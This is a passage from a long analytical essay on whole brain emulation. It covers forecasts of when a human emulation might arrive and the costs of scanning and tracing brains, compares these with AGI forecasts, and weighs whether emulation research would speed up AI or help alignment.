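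- a delay before scanning succeeds, with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of ten;
- a much more uncertain delay before neuroscientists can turn a scan into a working model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

The first three inputs determine when a project can afford enough computing power. The others determine when scanning and neuroscience are ready. Emulation has to wait for whichever comes last:

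T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

The median date was 2064, with a quarter of successful futures arriving by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4% arrived before 2040.

These percentages leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. Computers never became good enough in 20% of the runs, so emulation had arrived in half of all runs by around 2070. When Sandberg used a different history of computer prices, the median date among successful runs was earlier, at 2059, but 51% of the runs failed, so with those data emulation never becomes more likely than not. The model also assumes that neuroscientists can eventually solve their part of the problem, which Sandberg calls optimistic.

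The choice of data also changed which technology most often arrived last. With the main dataset, hardware was last in 56% of successful runs and neuroscience in 35%. With the alternative, hardware was last in 32% and neuroscience in 51%. The order affects how much warning people would get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can watch the price of a human emulation fall. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough might come suddenly, after decades of little apparent progress. Computers might by then be so cheap that people could run a great many emulations at once.

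Sandberg says that the model mostly combines his own guesses, so it would be a mistake to treat 2064 as a measurement. The weakest guess is the delay for neuroscience, because no one can tell which past projects neuroscience resembles until they know what kind of problem it is. The model is still useful for showing how a range of guesses turns into a range of dates.

### Current dates for a mouse and a human

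Schons gives more recent estimates, which assume that somebody first emulates an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. A convincing mouse emulation might then cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and a human one might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times as high. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. Together, these estimates put a human emulation anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s.

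The earliest of these dates is for a generic human brain. Modellers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals, so Schons expects the first emulations not to preserve anyone's personality or memories. They would reach rung 4 at best on Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition broadly agrees with the dates but suggests that the result would be a frozen emulation, which would fall short of rung 4.

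The main reason for optimism is the falling cost of connectomes. In 2023, Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* recommended a complete mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. According to Schons, the report estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for paying people to correct the tracing. Schons now thinks the whole job could take about five years and cost $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research that cuts the human correction work about 80-fold. The nonprofit E11 Bio is working on protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, which would make them much easier to tell apart.

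The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent connectomes of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mapping a whole brain for around $1 billion would require the price to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. Schons estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for equipment and storage. That is more than the tens of billions forecast for the entire emulation, so the forecast depends on prices continuing to fall.

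More money could bring the dates forward. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. According to the memo, funding specifically for emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. AI could speed up the work too, but Schons doubts that its gains would multiply through dozens of sequential steps, many of which involve delicate tissue handling. That seems right for AI that assists human scientists, but less obviously so for AI that could run the laboratories itself.

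### How long it would take to scan a human brain

The memo works out the cost of scanning a human brain by electron microscopy and by expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can show its synapses.

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10^17 cubes measuring ten nanometres on each side. A fast electron microscope can image up to 200 million of these cubes a second, so one microscope would need about 80 years to image the whole brain, and 20 would need about four. The memo is worded as if somebody has already done this, but it also acknowledges that no mouse connectome exists, so the four-year figure is an estimate.

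A human brain is 2,400 times larger:

80 × 2,400 ≈ 190,000 microscope-years

Each microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, lasts three to five years and costs about as much again to maintain. The memo puts the total at around $100 billion, but its inputs are consistent with totals from about $40 billion to more than $1 trillion.

With expansion microscopy, the best current system for this purpose imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take about 900,000 microscope-years. Other light microscopes already collect data 56 times faster, though not yet at the resolution needed to trace every connection. If engineers could combine their speed with the tissue preparation of the slower system, the requirement would fall to

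900,000 / 56 ≈ 16,000 microscope-years

At up to $250,000 per microscope, a scan lasting one year would need about $4 billion of equipment.

Almost all of expansion microscopy's cost advantage over electron microscopy depends on a combination of technologies that nobody has demonstrated. The existing system would cost nearly $70 billion, assuming each microscope costs perhaps $300,000 and is used for four years. That is not much less than the estimate for electron microscopy, given how rough both estimates are. Expansion microscopy also allows dyes to show which molecules are present at a synapse, but technicians can label only four to six kinds at a time. Seeing 20 would take several rounds of staining and imaging, and the cost would rise with each round.

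People or software would then have to check the tracing. Reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting errors in the best-known map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours. Cutting that 80-fold would still leave nearly four billion hours, or close to two million years of full-time work. A human connectome therefore depends on software whose tracing needs almost no checking, and many researchers expect to have such software soon.

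### Hanson's case that emulations would come first

The economist Robin Hanson gave the best-known argument that AI would take longer than emulation in *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post. He had worked as an AI researcher in the 1980s and 1990s and had attended the 2007 Oxford workshop on emulation. He argued that AI still needed many separate insights, which were coming slowly, while emulation needed scans, models of cells and fast computers. If emulation was possible by mid-century and AI was hundreds of years away, emulation would come well before AI.

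Hanson estimated that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous 20 years, at least in the areas he knew best. Colleagues at a conference roughly agreed. If a field has covered a fraction p of the distance in n years and continues at the same speed, the time remaining is

n/p − n

For n = 20, this gives 180 years at 10% and 380 years at 5%. Hanson concluded more cautiously that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

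Over the next five years, Hanson put the same question to experts in other subfields. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for representing knowledge, and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. A robotics researcher put progress in grasping objects at less than 1%, while Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability 20 years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had defined it at the start of the period, so that they wouldn't choose only areas that had turned out well.

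AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) checked the calculation against a larger survey. Hanson's sample of about 15 experts implied a median of 372 years from 2020, or 2392. In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers answered almost the same question, and the 107 usable answers implied 36 years, or 2056. Some of the difference came from experience, since Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their subfield. Answers from the eight people in the 2016 survey with that much experience implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24.

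If progress has been speeding up, veterans will give longer estimates than newcomers even when everybody is right about the past, because veterans' averages include more of the slow years. The difference need not mean that veterans are wiser or that newcomers are too excitable. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating, as did four of the nine people in Hanson's sample whose views on the question are known.

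Suppose, for example, that a field covers 1 unit of distance in its first five years, then 2, 4 and 8 in the next three five-year periods. If the 15 units it has covered after 20 years are 5% of the way, it has 285 left. At its average speed so far, it would need another 380 years. If its speed keeps doubling every five years, it would need about 21. Nobody in 2012 could know that progress would speed up so much, but the method didn't show how much its estimates would change if it did.

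Hanson's extrapolation has held up poorly. Cardie's answer implied that language processing would reach human level around 2093, but today's language models already do most of what that field was attempting in 2013. In 2017, Thore Husfeldt told Hanson that research on explanations people can understand had come less than 0.5% of the way to human level in 20 years, which implies a wait of nearly 4,000 years, yet people now routinely ask chatbots to explain things. Not all of the experts' estimates were wrong, since robotics has moved more slowly.

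The extrapolation also assumed that AI would have to master most of its subfields separately. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggested that researchers might instead expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce AI with the full range of human skills. This is much closer to what happened, since general-purpose models brought rapid progress in many subfields at once.

This doesn't undermine the other half of Hanson's argument, that a project could copy a brain without first understanding intelligence. But progress on emulation hasn't sped up comparably, so there is now little reason to expect it to arrive first.

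### The newest forecasts of AGI

In the spring of 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) forecast when AGI would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected the agreement to come in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

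These dates are for a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as a person. AGI, defined here as a system that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, could arrive years earlier.

The panel also seems to have underestimated how fast AI was moving. Its median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI could complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time on METR's tests. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. The panel's dates for AGI are therefore more likely to be too late than too early, though they may still be right, since writing software is only one kind of work.

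Forecasters who focus on AI research often choose an earlier milestone. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. The project's expected dates were slightly earlier than in its previous update. An Automated Coder wouldn't have to be good at law or medicine, so a forecast for it isn't a forecast for AGI, though such an AI could speed up the research that leads to AGI.

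Forecasts of AGI and of emulation overlap more than the memo on emulation claims. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It says there is "essentially no overlap" between the two sets of forecasts, and that everyone who has thought about the question seems to agree. But Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and the expert panel's median for AGI is 2050. A rough combination of the panel's figures gives a 40% chance that AGI, as the panel defines it, won't exist by 2065, a year after Sandberg's median date for emulation.

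The memo is probably still right that AGI will come first. Schons's date depends on a series of difficult projects going well, and it is only for emulating a generic brain, while the panel's date is a middle estimate for a system that would outperform most professionals. If the dates for emulation move later or those for AGI move earlier, most of the overlap disappears. Emulation would have a real chance of coming first if AI progress stalled for decades, or if governments stopped it while brain research continued.

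### Why emulation would still take time after AGI

AGI could speed up emulation. According to the memo, if AGI arrived tomorrow, a human emulation would probably take about a year or more. Advanced AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write better simulation software very quickly, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to soak through tissue.

**Finding the update rules would take 3 to 12 months.** Each batch of lab-grown neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature before experiments can start. If molecular simulations could supply most of the rules, two batches might be enough, one to help find the rules and another to check them. That would take 3 to 6 months. Otherwise, three or four batches would be needed, which would take 6 to 12 months.

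**Testing the whole process on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months.** The team would scan at least one mouse brain, build the emulation and compare its behaviour with a real mouse's. With the faster expansion microscopes, scanning a mouse brain would take about seven microscope-years, so 80 microscopes could do it in about a month. If the emulation didn't behave like a real mouse, the difficulty would be finding out why. The scan might have missed an important molecule, or the rules might work in a dish but not in a brain. Each new attempt would take weeks or months.

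**Scanning the person would take another 2 to 4 months.** Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, and more equipment wouldn't shorten it. More microscopes would speed up the scan that follows.

These steps mostly have to happen in order. A mouse emulation can't test the update rules until the team has at least a first version of them. The team also shouldn't scan a person until the mouse emulation works, because the scan destroys the brain and can't be repeated. The three ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. The memo's very optimistic total is about six months, which assumes that everything works the first time and that somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment. Its more realistic estimate is more than 12 months.

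Building the microscopes could take longer than this schedule allows. A scan that requires 16,000 microscope-years would need 48,000 microscopes to finish in four months, or 96,000 to finish in two. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo assumes that factories could build the rest while the team worked on the update rules. The instruments are fairly simple, but production would have to increase more than a hundredfold in about a year, starting with a design that doesn't yet exist. A slower scan would need fewer microscopes, but with 16,000 the scan alone would take a year.

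The memo's schedule is also optimistic because it starts at AGI but relies on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to remove every obstacle that isn't physical. AI that only matched skilled people could work in large numbers and without rest, but it might still need years to find the update rules. If superintelligence took a few years to follow AGI, most of the wait between AGI and emulation might pass before the AI that the schedule relies on existed.

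Work done before AGI could shorten the wait. A finished mouse connectome would help, but only if the scan had recorded the right molecules, and nobody can know which molecules those are until they understand the update rules. Better simulations would probably save more time because they could replace several batches of neurons. The team would still want at least one batch to check the results.

Superintelligent AI might also invent a much faster way to scan. The memo doubts this because the necessary information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres across. It estimates that describing a brain's synapses takes about 100 bits each:

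1.7 × 10^14 synapses × 100 bits = 1.7 × 10^16 bits ≈ 2 petabytes

Existing alternatives are far from practical. X-rays can image fixed tissue without slicing it, but at current speeds imaging a human brain would take millions of years. Another method gives each neuron a DNA barcode and reads the connections by sequencing, but it would require infecting all 86 billion neurons of a living brain with a virus.

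This is a good argument against instant scanning but a weaker one against faster scanning. The images of a human brain would fill about 10^21 bytes, some 500,000 times the two petabytes of useful information in them. A method that collected less of the unnecessary data might be much quicker, and by the memo's own account, little effort went into looking for one.

Caution would lengthen the schedule. A responsible team might insist on emulating several mice and then a monkey before destroying a person's brain. It would also need to know whether an emulation stays sane and keeps learning normally over months or years. Some of that testing could go faster than real time, since the memo estimates that emulations might run at up to five times human speed. But the team would also need to compare the emulation with a living animal, so checking a year of a mouse's learning would take a year.

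## How research on one route affects the other

AI can speed up emulation before it reaches AGI. Software already does most of the neuron tracing, which used to be by far the largest cost of mapping a brain. Brain research may also help AI development. Some people who worry about AI think that help would be dangerous enough to make emulation research a mistake, even though they would welcome a finished emulation.

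### How AI made brain maps cheaper

A brain scan is a huge stack of images made of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. Tracing the neurons means deciding which voxels belong to which cell. People trace some neurons by hand, and a neural network learns from their examples, much as other networks learn to recognise faces. The network then works through the scan in small, overlapping blocks, and other programs join the blocks together and mark the synapses. The network and these programs are task-specific AI, and they work without a theory of how brains think.

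The software can lose a fibre partway along, which splits one neuron into pieces, or run two touching fibres together, which merges two neurons into one. Either mistake assigns synapses to the wrong cell. Such mistakes are hard to avoid because the fibres are so long. A fibre that runs for one millimetre through slices 30 nanometres thick crosses about 33,000 of them. If the software went wrong only once in every 10,000 slices, its chance of following the whole fibre correctly would be

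0.9999^33,000 ≈ 4%

People therefore had to check almost everything, and their wages made up most of the cost. Wellcome estimated that correcting a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Imaging made up less than 5% of the total.

Let I be the cost of imaging, P the cost of correction by people, and s the factor by which better software reduces the correction work. Then

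total = I + P/s

At the midpoints of Wellcome's ranges, imaging a mouse brain costs $250 million and correcting the software's tracing costs $14 billion. If PATHFINDER's 80-fold cut in correction costs holds up across a whole mouse brain, the total will fall from $14.25 billion to about $425 million. Imaging will then be the main expense, and further savings will have to come mostly from making it cheaper, because even software that needed no correction would only bring the total down to $250 million.

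Storage would become a noticeable cost too. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the images of a human brain would fill about ten exabytes (ten million terabytes) even after 100-fold compression. Renting that much cloud storage would cost about $2.4 billion a year, though buying the hardware might cost $100 million to $500 million.

### Where AI helps less

Laboratory work gains less from better software. In the search for the update rules, a very capable AI could reduce the number of experiments on lab-grown neurons by choosing more informative ones, but it couldn't do much to lower the price of each experiment, because the cells would still need the same nutrients and microscope time.

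Simulating a synapse molecule by molecule is different because, according to the memo, AI could reduce both the number of simulations and the cost of each. The ten-second simulation described earlier would have to cover minutes to hours to capture lasting changes in a synapse, which multiplies the cost by 100 to 1,000. Including the other relevant processes multiplies it by another 10 to 100. Even on graphics processors, one simulated measurement might cost $20,000 to $2 million.

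Each simulation records a whole history, so it might provide as much information as 10 to 100 laboratory measurements, but that information would still cost perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much as it would from the laboratory. Better algorithms could narrow the gap by following groups of molecules instead of every molecule. Developing them takes mathematics and programming, where AI has been improving fastest, so this part of emulation could speed up suddenly while experiments on cell cultures continue at their usual pace.

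AI also helps emulation indirectly. Eth describes a loop in which AI improves the design of computer chips, and better chips speed up AI research, neuroscience and nanotechnology. Faster AI progress therefore brings emulation closer, but it brings AGI closer more directly, so it is no reason to expect emulation to arrive first.

### The case against emulation research

The essay against emulation research has no quarrel with emulations themselves. It suggests that an emulated human could improve their own mind and then help to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that this would probably be worth the considerable risks. What it objects to is the research needed to get there. The argument has four premises:

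1. A project to emulate a human brain will produce partial emulations well before it produces a whole one.
2. Some of these partial emulations will help people build more capable AI.
3. AI developers will get hold of them.
4. The project will probably fall short of a whole emulation.

If all four are true, emulation research usually speeds up AI without producing an emulation. In the essay's rough terms, solving nearly all the problems would be great, but solving 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad.

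The trade-off is easier to see in symbols. Let p be the chance that the project delivers a whole emulation in time to help, and B the benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that its partial results speed up AI, and H the harm if they do. The project is worth funding only if

p · B > q · H

The essay holds that p is small and q is large. Even success doesn't remove the harm, because the partial results come out first. The essay assumes that faster AI progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who thinks faster progress is good would count H as a benefit and draw the opposite conclusion.

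### Partial emulations come first

The premise about order is the easiest to accept, because an emulation needs many kinds of knowledge and some are much easier to get than others. Researchers can study the surface of a brain more easily than its depths, common cells more easily than rare ones, and fast electrical signals more easily than slow chemical changes. The essay describes an exception in which a team spends 95% of the project building a scanner, collects no brain data in the meantime and then gets everything at once, but it calls this very unlikely. Progress so far supports the premise, since researchers have useful models of how a fly feeds and how a fish holds its eyes still but have not emulated a whole animal.

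Careful testing adds to the problem. One critic of the essay replied that any decent project would start with fruit flies, then move on to mice and small primates before attempting a human. This would help avoid a badly made human emulation, but it would also mean that working models of a mouse and a monkey existed for years beforehand. Somebody else could take the mouse model, enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result to do useful work. The critic doubted that an emulated mouse could ever become dangerous, but the essay's argument concerned what other people might build from one.

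A copy-only project, which would learn as little as possible about the brain, would probably not avoid this. It would extract no algorithms, build no small test models, and disband without publishing anything if it failed. But a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex, and its methods would spread as staff changed jobs, as would the knowledge that such copying is possible.

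A secret project that did all the research in one go would face the same difficulty for many years. According to the essay, a project of that size would probably leak.

This premise is partly true by definition, though, because the essay counts an accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation, and sometimes includes the tools and knowledge needed to build one. Something in so broad a category will come before whole brain emulation, but it is much less obvious that any particular item would help an AI developer.

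### What an AI developer could use

A snapshot of a brain would probably not be very useful to AI developers. It might preserve what a person knew, but language models already store a great deal of knowledge and apply it well. The essay also argues that a model that behaved like a person for one minute would be about as useful as a modern language model. Developers would gain more from learning how brains acquire new ideas from little experience, so the danger lies mostly in the update rules. An emulation project can't avoid this danger by leaving those rules out, because an emulation that couldn't learn would lack most of what makes a person useful.

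Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2023 that connectomics differs from other emulation research. In Byrnes's view, the cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm throughout, so someone trying to work out that algorithm could study a small patch. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, as well as the MICrONS map. Mapping the rest of the brain would show many more examples of the same thing, and a map is a snapshot that doesn't show the brain learning.

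Byrnes accepts the essay's main conclusion about projects that aim to emulate a whole human, but disagrees with its author about connectomics on its own. The author gives Byrnes's case a little credence but worries that human cortex might contain something mouse cortex doesn't, and that a published connectome would make partial emulations much easier for others to build. Byrnes seems more convincing on the mouse, because a developer interested in its cortex already has so much to work with, while much less is available for a human brain.

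*Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarises a workshop at which Randal Koene raised the possibility that emulation research could reveal the insights needed for superintelligent AI. After discussing it, Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI research very much, because emulation depends more on reproducing low-level processes than on discovering the brain's algorithms. This follows from the claim that a brain could be copied by understanding only its parts.

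Schons, however, describes emulations as tools for studying the computational solutions found in nature, so that people can use them elsewhere. The two positions are compatible. A team may not need to know how a brain learns in order to copy it, but once the copy runs, anyone with access can stop it, change one part and run it again, which would be far easier than experimenting on a living brain. Koene and Sandberg's argument is therefore less reassuring about the late stages of the work than about the early ones.

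People who hope an emulated person could outthink AI assume that a human brain can do something important that the AI of the time can't. But shortly before the emulation was finished, researchers would already have put most of that ability into a computer, where AI developers could use it. If brains have no such advantage, developers would have little to take, but the emulation would also be less valuable. This argument doesn't apply if people want emulations for other reasons, such as having a trustworthy adviser or a reliable record of human values.

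An emulation could also be partial because it lacks some human quality, rather than because it covers only part of a brain. At the 2019 workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, suggested that there might be an "uncanny valley" of very capable emulations that aren't quite human. If removing some human quality made an emulation better at its job, somebody might remove it on purpose. Wiley reports that Tallinn worried emulations could in this way set off rapid growth in machine ability that ordinary AI would not have set off.

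Another objection is that AI companies are making rapid progress without neuroscience, so a little help from it would hardly matter to them. The essay's author replied that it would matter during a pause. If governments stopped companies from training larger models, new algorithms would become the main way to make progress, and emulation research could supply them without anybody calling it AI research. That seems right, but it makes the argument depend on a pause that hasn't happened. Without one, brain research's contribution has to be weighed against everything else that is speeding up AI.

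### What AI has taken from neuroscience so far

Neuroscience and AI have both advanced quickly in recent years with only loose connections between them. In an appendix written mostly by Claude, the memo sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, by how much neuroscience contributed to them. It contributed a lot to two: the idea of a neural network, which the appendix dates to 1958, and the convolutional network of 1989, which looks for the same features in every part of an image. Five more have a weak connection to neuroscience, and the other 13 have none. Those 13 include the transformer, the diffusion models used to generate pictures, and backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight.

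Some ideas that AI appears to have borrowed from neuroscience actually passed from AI to neuroscience. One is temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from changes in its own predictions of future reward. Richard Sutton developed it in 1988 from behavioural psychology and the mathematics of planning. Nearly a decade later, Wolfram Schultz's findings about dopamine showed that the brain does something similar, which neuroscientists found because AI researchers had already described the algorithm.

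The memo uses this record to estimate how much a one-off investment of $100 million in emulation research would speed up AI:

time gained = F₁ × F₂ × 365 days

F₁ is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, and F₂ is the investment divided by annual spending on the relevant neuroscience (about $1 billion to $2 billion).

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress (F₁) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
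| Investment's share of relevant neuroscience (F₂) | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time by which AI arrives earlier | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The memo's central figure for F₁, 3%, is a judgement. Neuroscience's contribution is about 20% on a generous count over the whole history of the field, but more like 5% over the last 15 years and almost nothing over the last five. The memo gives zero as the single most likely value, but uses 3% in case that is wrong.

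The essay explains the same record differently, saying that emulation is hard and hasn't got very far, so AI developers have had little to take from it. If that is the reason, the past is weak evidence of what would happen once somebody was close to a working emulation. The memo partly allows for this possibility. If there is a 20% chance each decade that neuroscience supplies a missing insight that brings AI forward by five years, the expected gain is one year per decade, or 10%, which is the table's high value for F₁.

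An average of four days can hide a small chance of a much larger effect. A 1-in-500 chance of bringing AI forward by five years also averages out to about four days, and someone who thinks AI could kill everybody might not consider that risk negligible. The calculation also treats funding for emulation like any other neuroscience funding. A project that directly studied the brain's learning rules could be much more useful to AI developers, per dollar, than one that mapped another fly brain.

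The effect also depends on the size of the investment. The estimate that AI would arrive about a day sooner is for a $100 million programme, which couldn't produce a human emulation because that would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 80 days on the central estimate. It would probably grow more slowly, because researchers would run out of good experiments. The estimate does make H look small for a $100 million programme, but it is a weaker defence of a full attempt at emulation.

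### Why neuromorphic AI looked like the worst outcome

The older version of this worry concerned neuromorphic AI, which borrows some principles from the brain. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) predicted that attempts at emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted copy of a human mind. A programmer could get such a system to work without fully understanding it, which Bostrom compared to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred AI built from mathematical first principles, because its developers would be more likely to know what they were doing and might be able to prove theorems about how it would behave.

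Eth plotted expected safety against likeness to the human brain as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it gets messier and harder to direct towards chosen goals, so safety falls steadily. Safety rises steeply only when the likeness is very close, because the AI then also inherits compassion and other human values. Emulation sits at the top right of the curve and neuromorphic AI at the lowest point, which is where a project that aims for emulation but stops halfway ends up.

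Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI, considered whether to speed up emulation. They thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation, and they gave only a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first. Their best guess was still that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The deciding reason was that doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. A reader pointed out that the same reasoning counts against accelerating de novo AI, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had announced the workshop's report, agreed.

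Another reader doubted that neuromorphic AI would come first, arguing that a model of a neuron gets you about as close to a mind as a transistor gets you to ordinary AI. Someone replied that neurons, unlike transistors, evolved for intelligence, and that a real brain shows how to put them together. Simpler parts of the brain could also be working in software before the whole. These are reasons neuromorphic AI might be easier than emulation, but it could still be hard. AI developers have had access to the worm's wiring for forty years and have gained little from it.

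Eth thought people could influence which technology came first, and proposed developing nanoscale neural probes that would record chemical activity inside the synapses of a living brain. The probes would help emulation more, because emulation would probably need such detail, whereas neuromorphic AI could use general principles and fill any gaps with ordinary algorithms.

One drawback of better probes is that they would also help neuromorphic AI catch up with de novo AI. Eth argued that they could still make neuromorphic AI less likely to come first. Emulation and neuromorphic AI rely on similar research and might finish close together, so a small advance could change which of them came first. If de novo AI finished long before or long after both, the same advance would rarely change its place in the order. Eth also preferred speeding up probes to slowing down neuroscience, because few people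 worked on probes and trying to hold back a whole field would meet strong resistance.

General-purpose models are now far ahead of both brain-based routes, so the race no longer looks like the one Eth described, and a gain of a few years for either route is unlikely to change which comes first. Fewer people can now expect emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's book on the subject, says that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who do expect this.

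Bostrom preferred de novo AI to neuromorphic AI because its builders might understand it deeply, but the builders of today's leading models don't understand them that well. They used enormous amounts of computing power and data in place of a theory, which is close to another path that Bostrom called undesirable for the same reason as neuromorphic AI. If de novo AI is also opaque, the left-hand side of the J is lower than Eth drew it, and neuromorphic AI may be little worse. Brain research would then be dangerous mostly because it could make AI arrive sooner or become more capable, rather than because it could replace a well-understood kind of AI with a mysterious one.

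### Flourish

The essay claims that AI developers would use partial knowledge of the brain, and there is now a real example. Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, intends to collect brain data at scales from the very small to whole circuits. One of its neuroscientists says the purpose is "to support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Flourish is seeking the functional understanding that an emulation project hopes not to need.

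With this much money involved, someone would probably exploit advances in brain scanning. Cheaper microscopes or better labels for molecules would be as useful to Flourish as to people who want to emulate a person, whatever their original purpose. AI developers are also good at turning half-understood ideas into working systems. The essay compares this to AI safety research, some of which, it argues, sped up the technology it was meant to make safe.

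Flourish is the nearest thing to a test of whether the knowledge will be useful. If it finds a principle in brain data that clearly improves AI, that would suggest, as the essay says, that the historical record is thin because neuroscience was immature. A failure would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that AI developers have little to learn from brains, that $500 million wasn't enough, or that there is no single core algorithm to find.

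Applying the memo's method to $500 million gives an expected gain of about four days, or 18 days at the top of its range. Flourish's investors presumably expect more. The method uses an average for all of neuroscience, whereas Flourish is spending its money on what AI developers would most like to know.

Flourish's research also affects the case for emulation. The essay concedes that if Flourish or a similar group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but hadn't yet used them to build a powerful AI, an emulation project would reveal little more about them, and it might be worth racing to finish an emulation. Until then, the essay argues, a talented emulation team could still find something Flourish would have missed, so the fact that others are already doing the research is no excuse for joining in.

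### Learning about human drives

Brain research could also help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to have. The Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* suggests that emulation could teach us enough about human nature to make alignment possible. This hope conflicts with Koene and Sandberg's reassurance. If a team can copy a brain without learning how it thinks, the work gives AI developers little they can use, but it also teaches very little about human nature. That understanding would have to come from later experiments on the emulation, which AI developers could also run.

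Byrnes makes a more specific proposal, based on the difference between learning and wanting. In the reinforcement learning formula given earlier, the reward r determines what a system learns to do, and the rest determines how it learns. Developers can build a very capable AI without knowing anything about the rewards that shape people, so research on those rewards could help with safety while doing little to speed up AI.

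Byrnes attributes most of the brain's learning to the cortex and related areas, and its innate drives to what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. Unlike the cortex, which is uniform, it consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons with their own jobs, such as keeping track of loneliness. A handful of laboratories specialise in studying these groups, and together they carefully characterise about ten a year. At that pace, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

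A connectome could speed this up by showing which groups connect to which, helping researchers decide where to look first. It wouldn't show which neurons are responsible for compassion, so researchers would still need a theory of what compassion requires and experiments to test it. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040, or after 2050 if funding is poor, which is late for anyone who expects AGI within ten years. Byrnes responds that AGI may take longer, and that decades-long research has to start early to be useful.

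One of the essay's two objections is that research which is safe because it avoids the workings of intelligence probably won't solve alignment, since it won't explain what happens to a mind's values when the mind can rethink and rebuild itself. Byrnes thinks this asks too much, because people hand the world on to their children without any guarantee of what the children will value. The essay replies that children are human, so we have good reason to expect their values to resemble ours, and that we have no such reason with a new kind of mind.

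The other objection is about trust. AI safety researchers have often said that a large gain in safety justified a small speed-up in AI, and in the author's view the results have been bad. Funders couldn't tell which trade-offs were worthwhile. Byrnes agrees with much of this history but thinks people should examine each proposal more sceptically, not reject them all. This disagreement reflects a difference in strategy. The author mainly wants to delay AGI for as long as possible, while Byrnes expects that delaying will eventually stop working and wants alignment research to be further along by then.

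Even a complete account of human drives might not be enough. People with much the same drives grow up kind or cruel, and *Superintelligence 27* notes that humans often aren't very nice. The hypothalamus is also involved in aggression, so a developer would have to choose which drives to copy and hope that they still worked without the others. The proposal suits an AI that learns from rewards throughout its life, as an animal does, but it is less clear where a human drive would fit in a language model that has learned mainly by predicting text.

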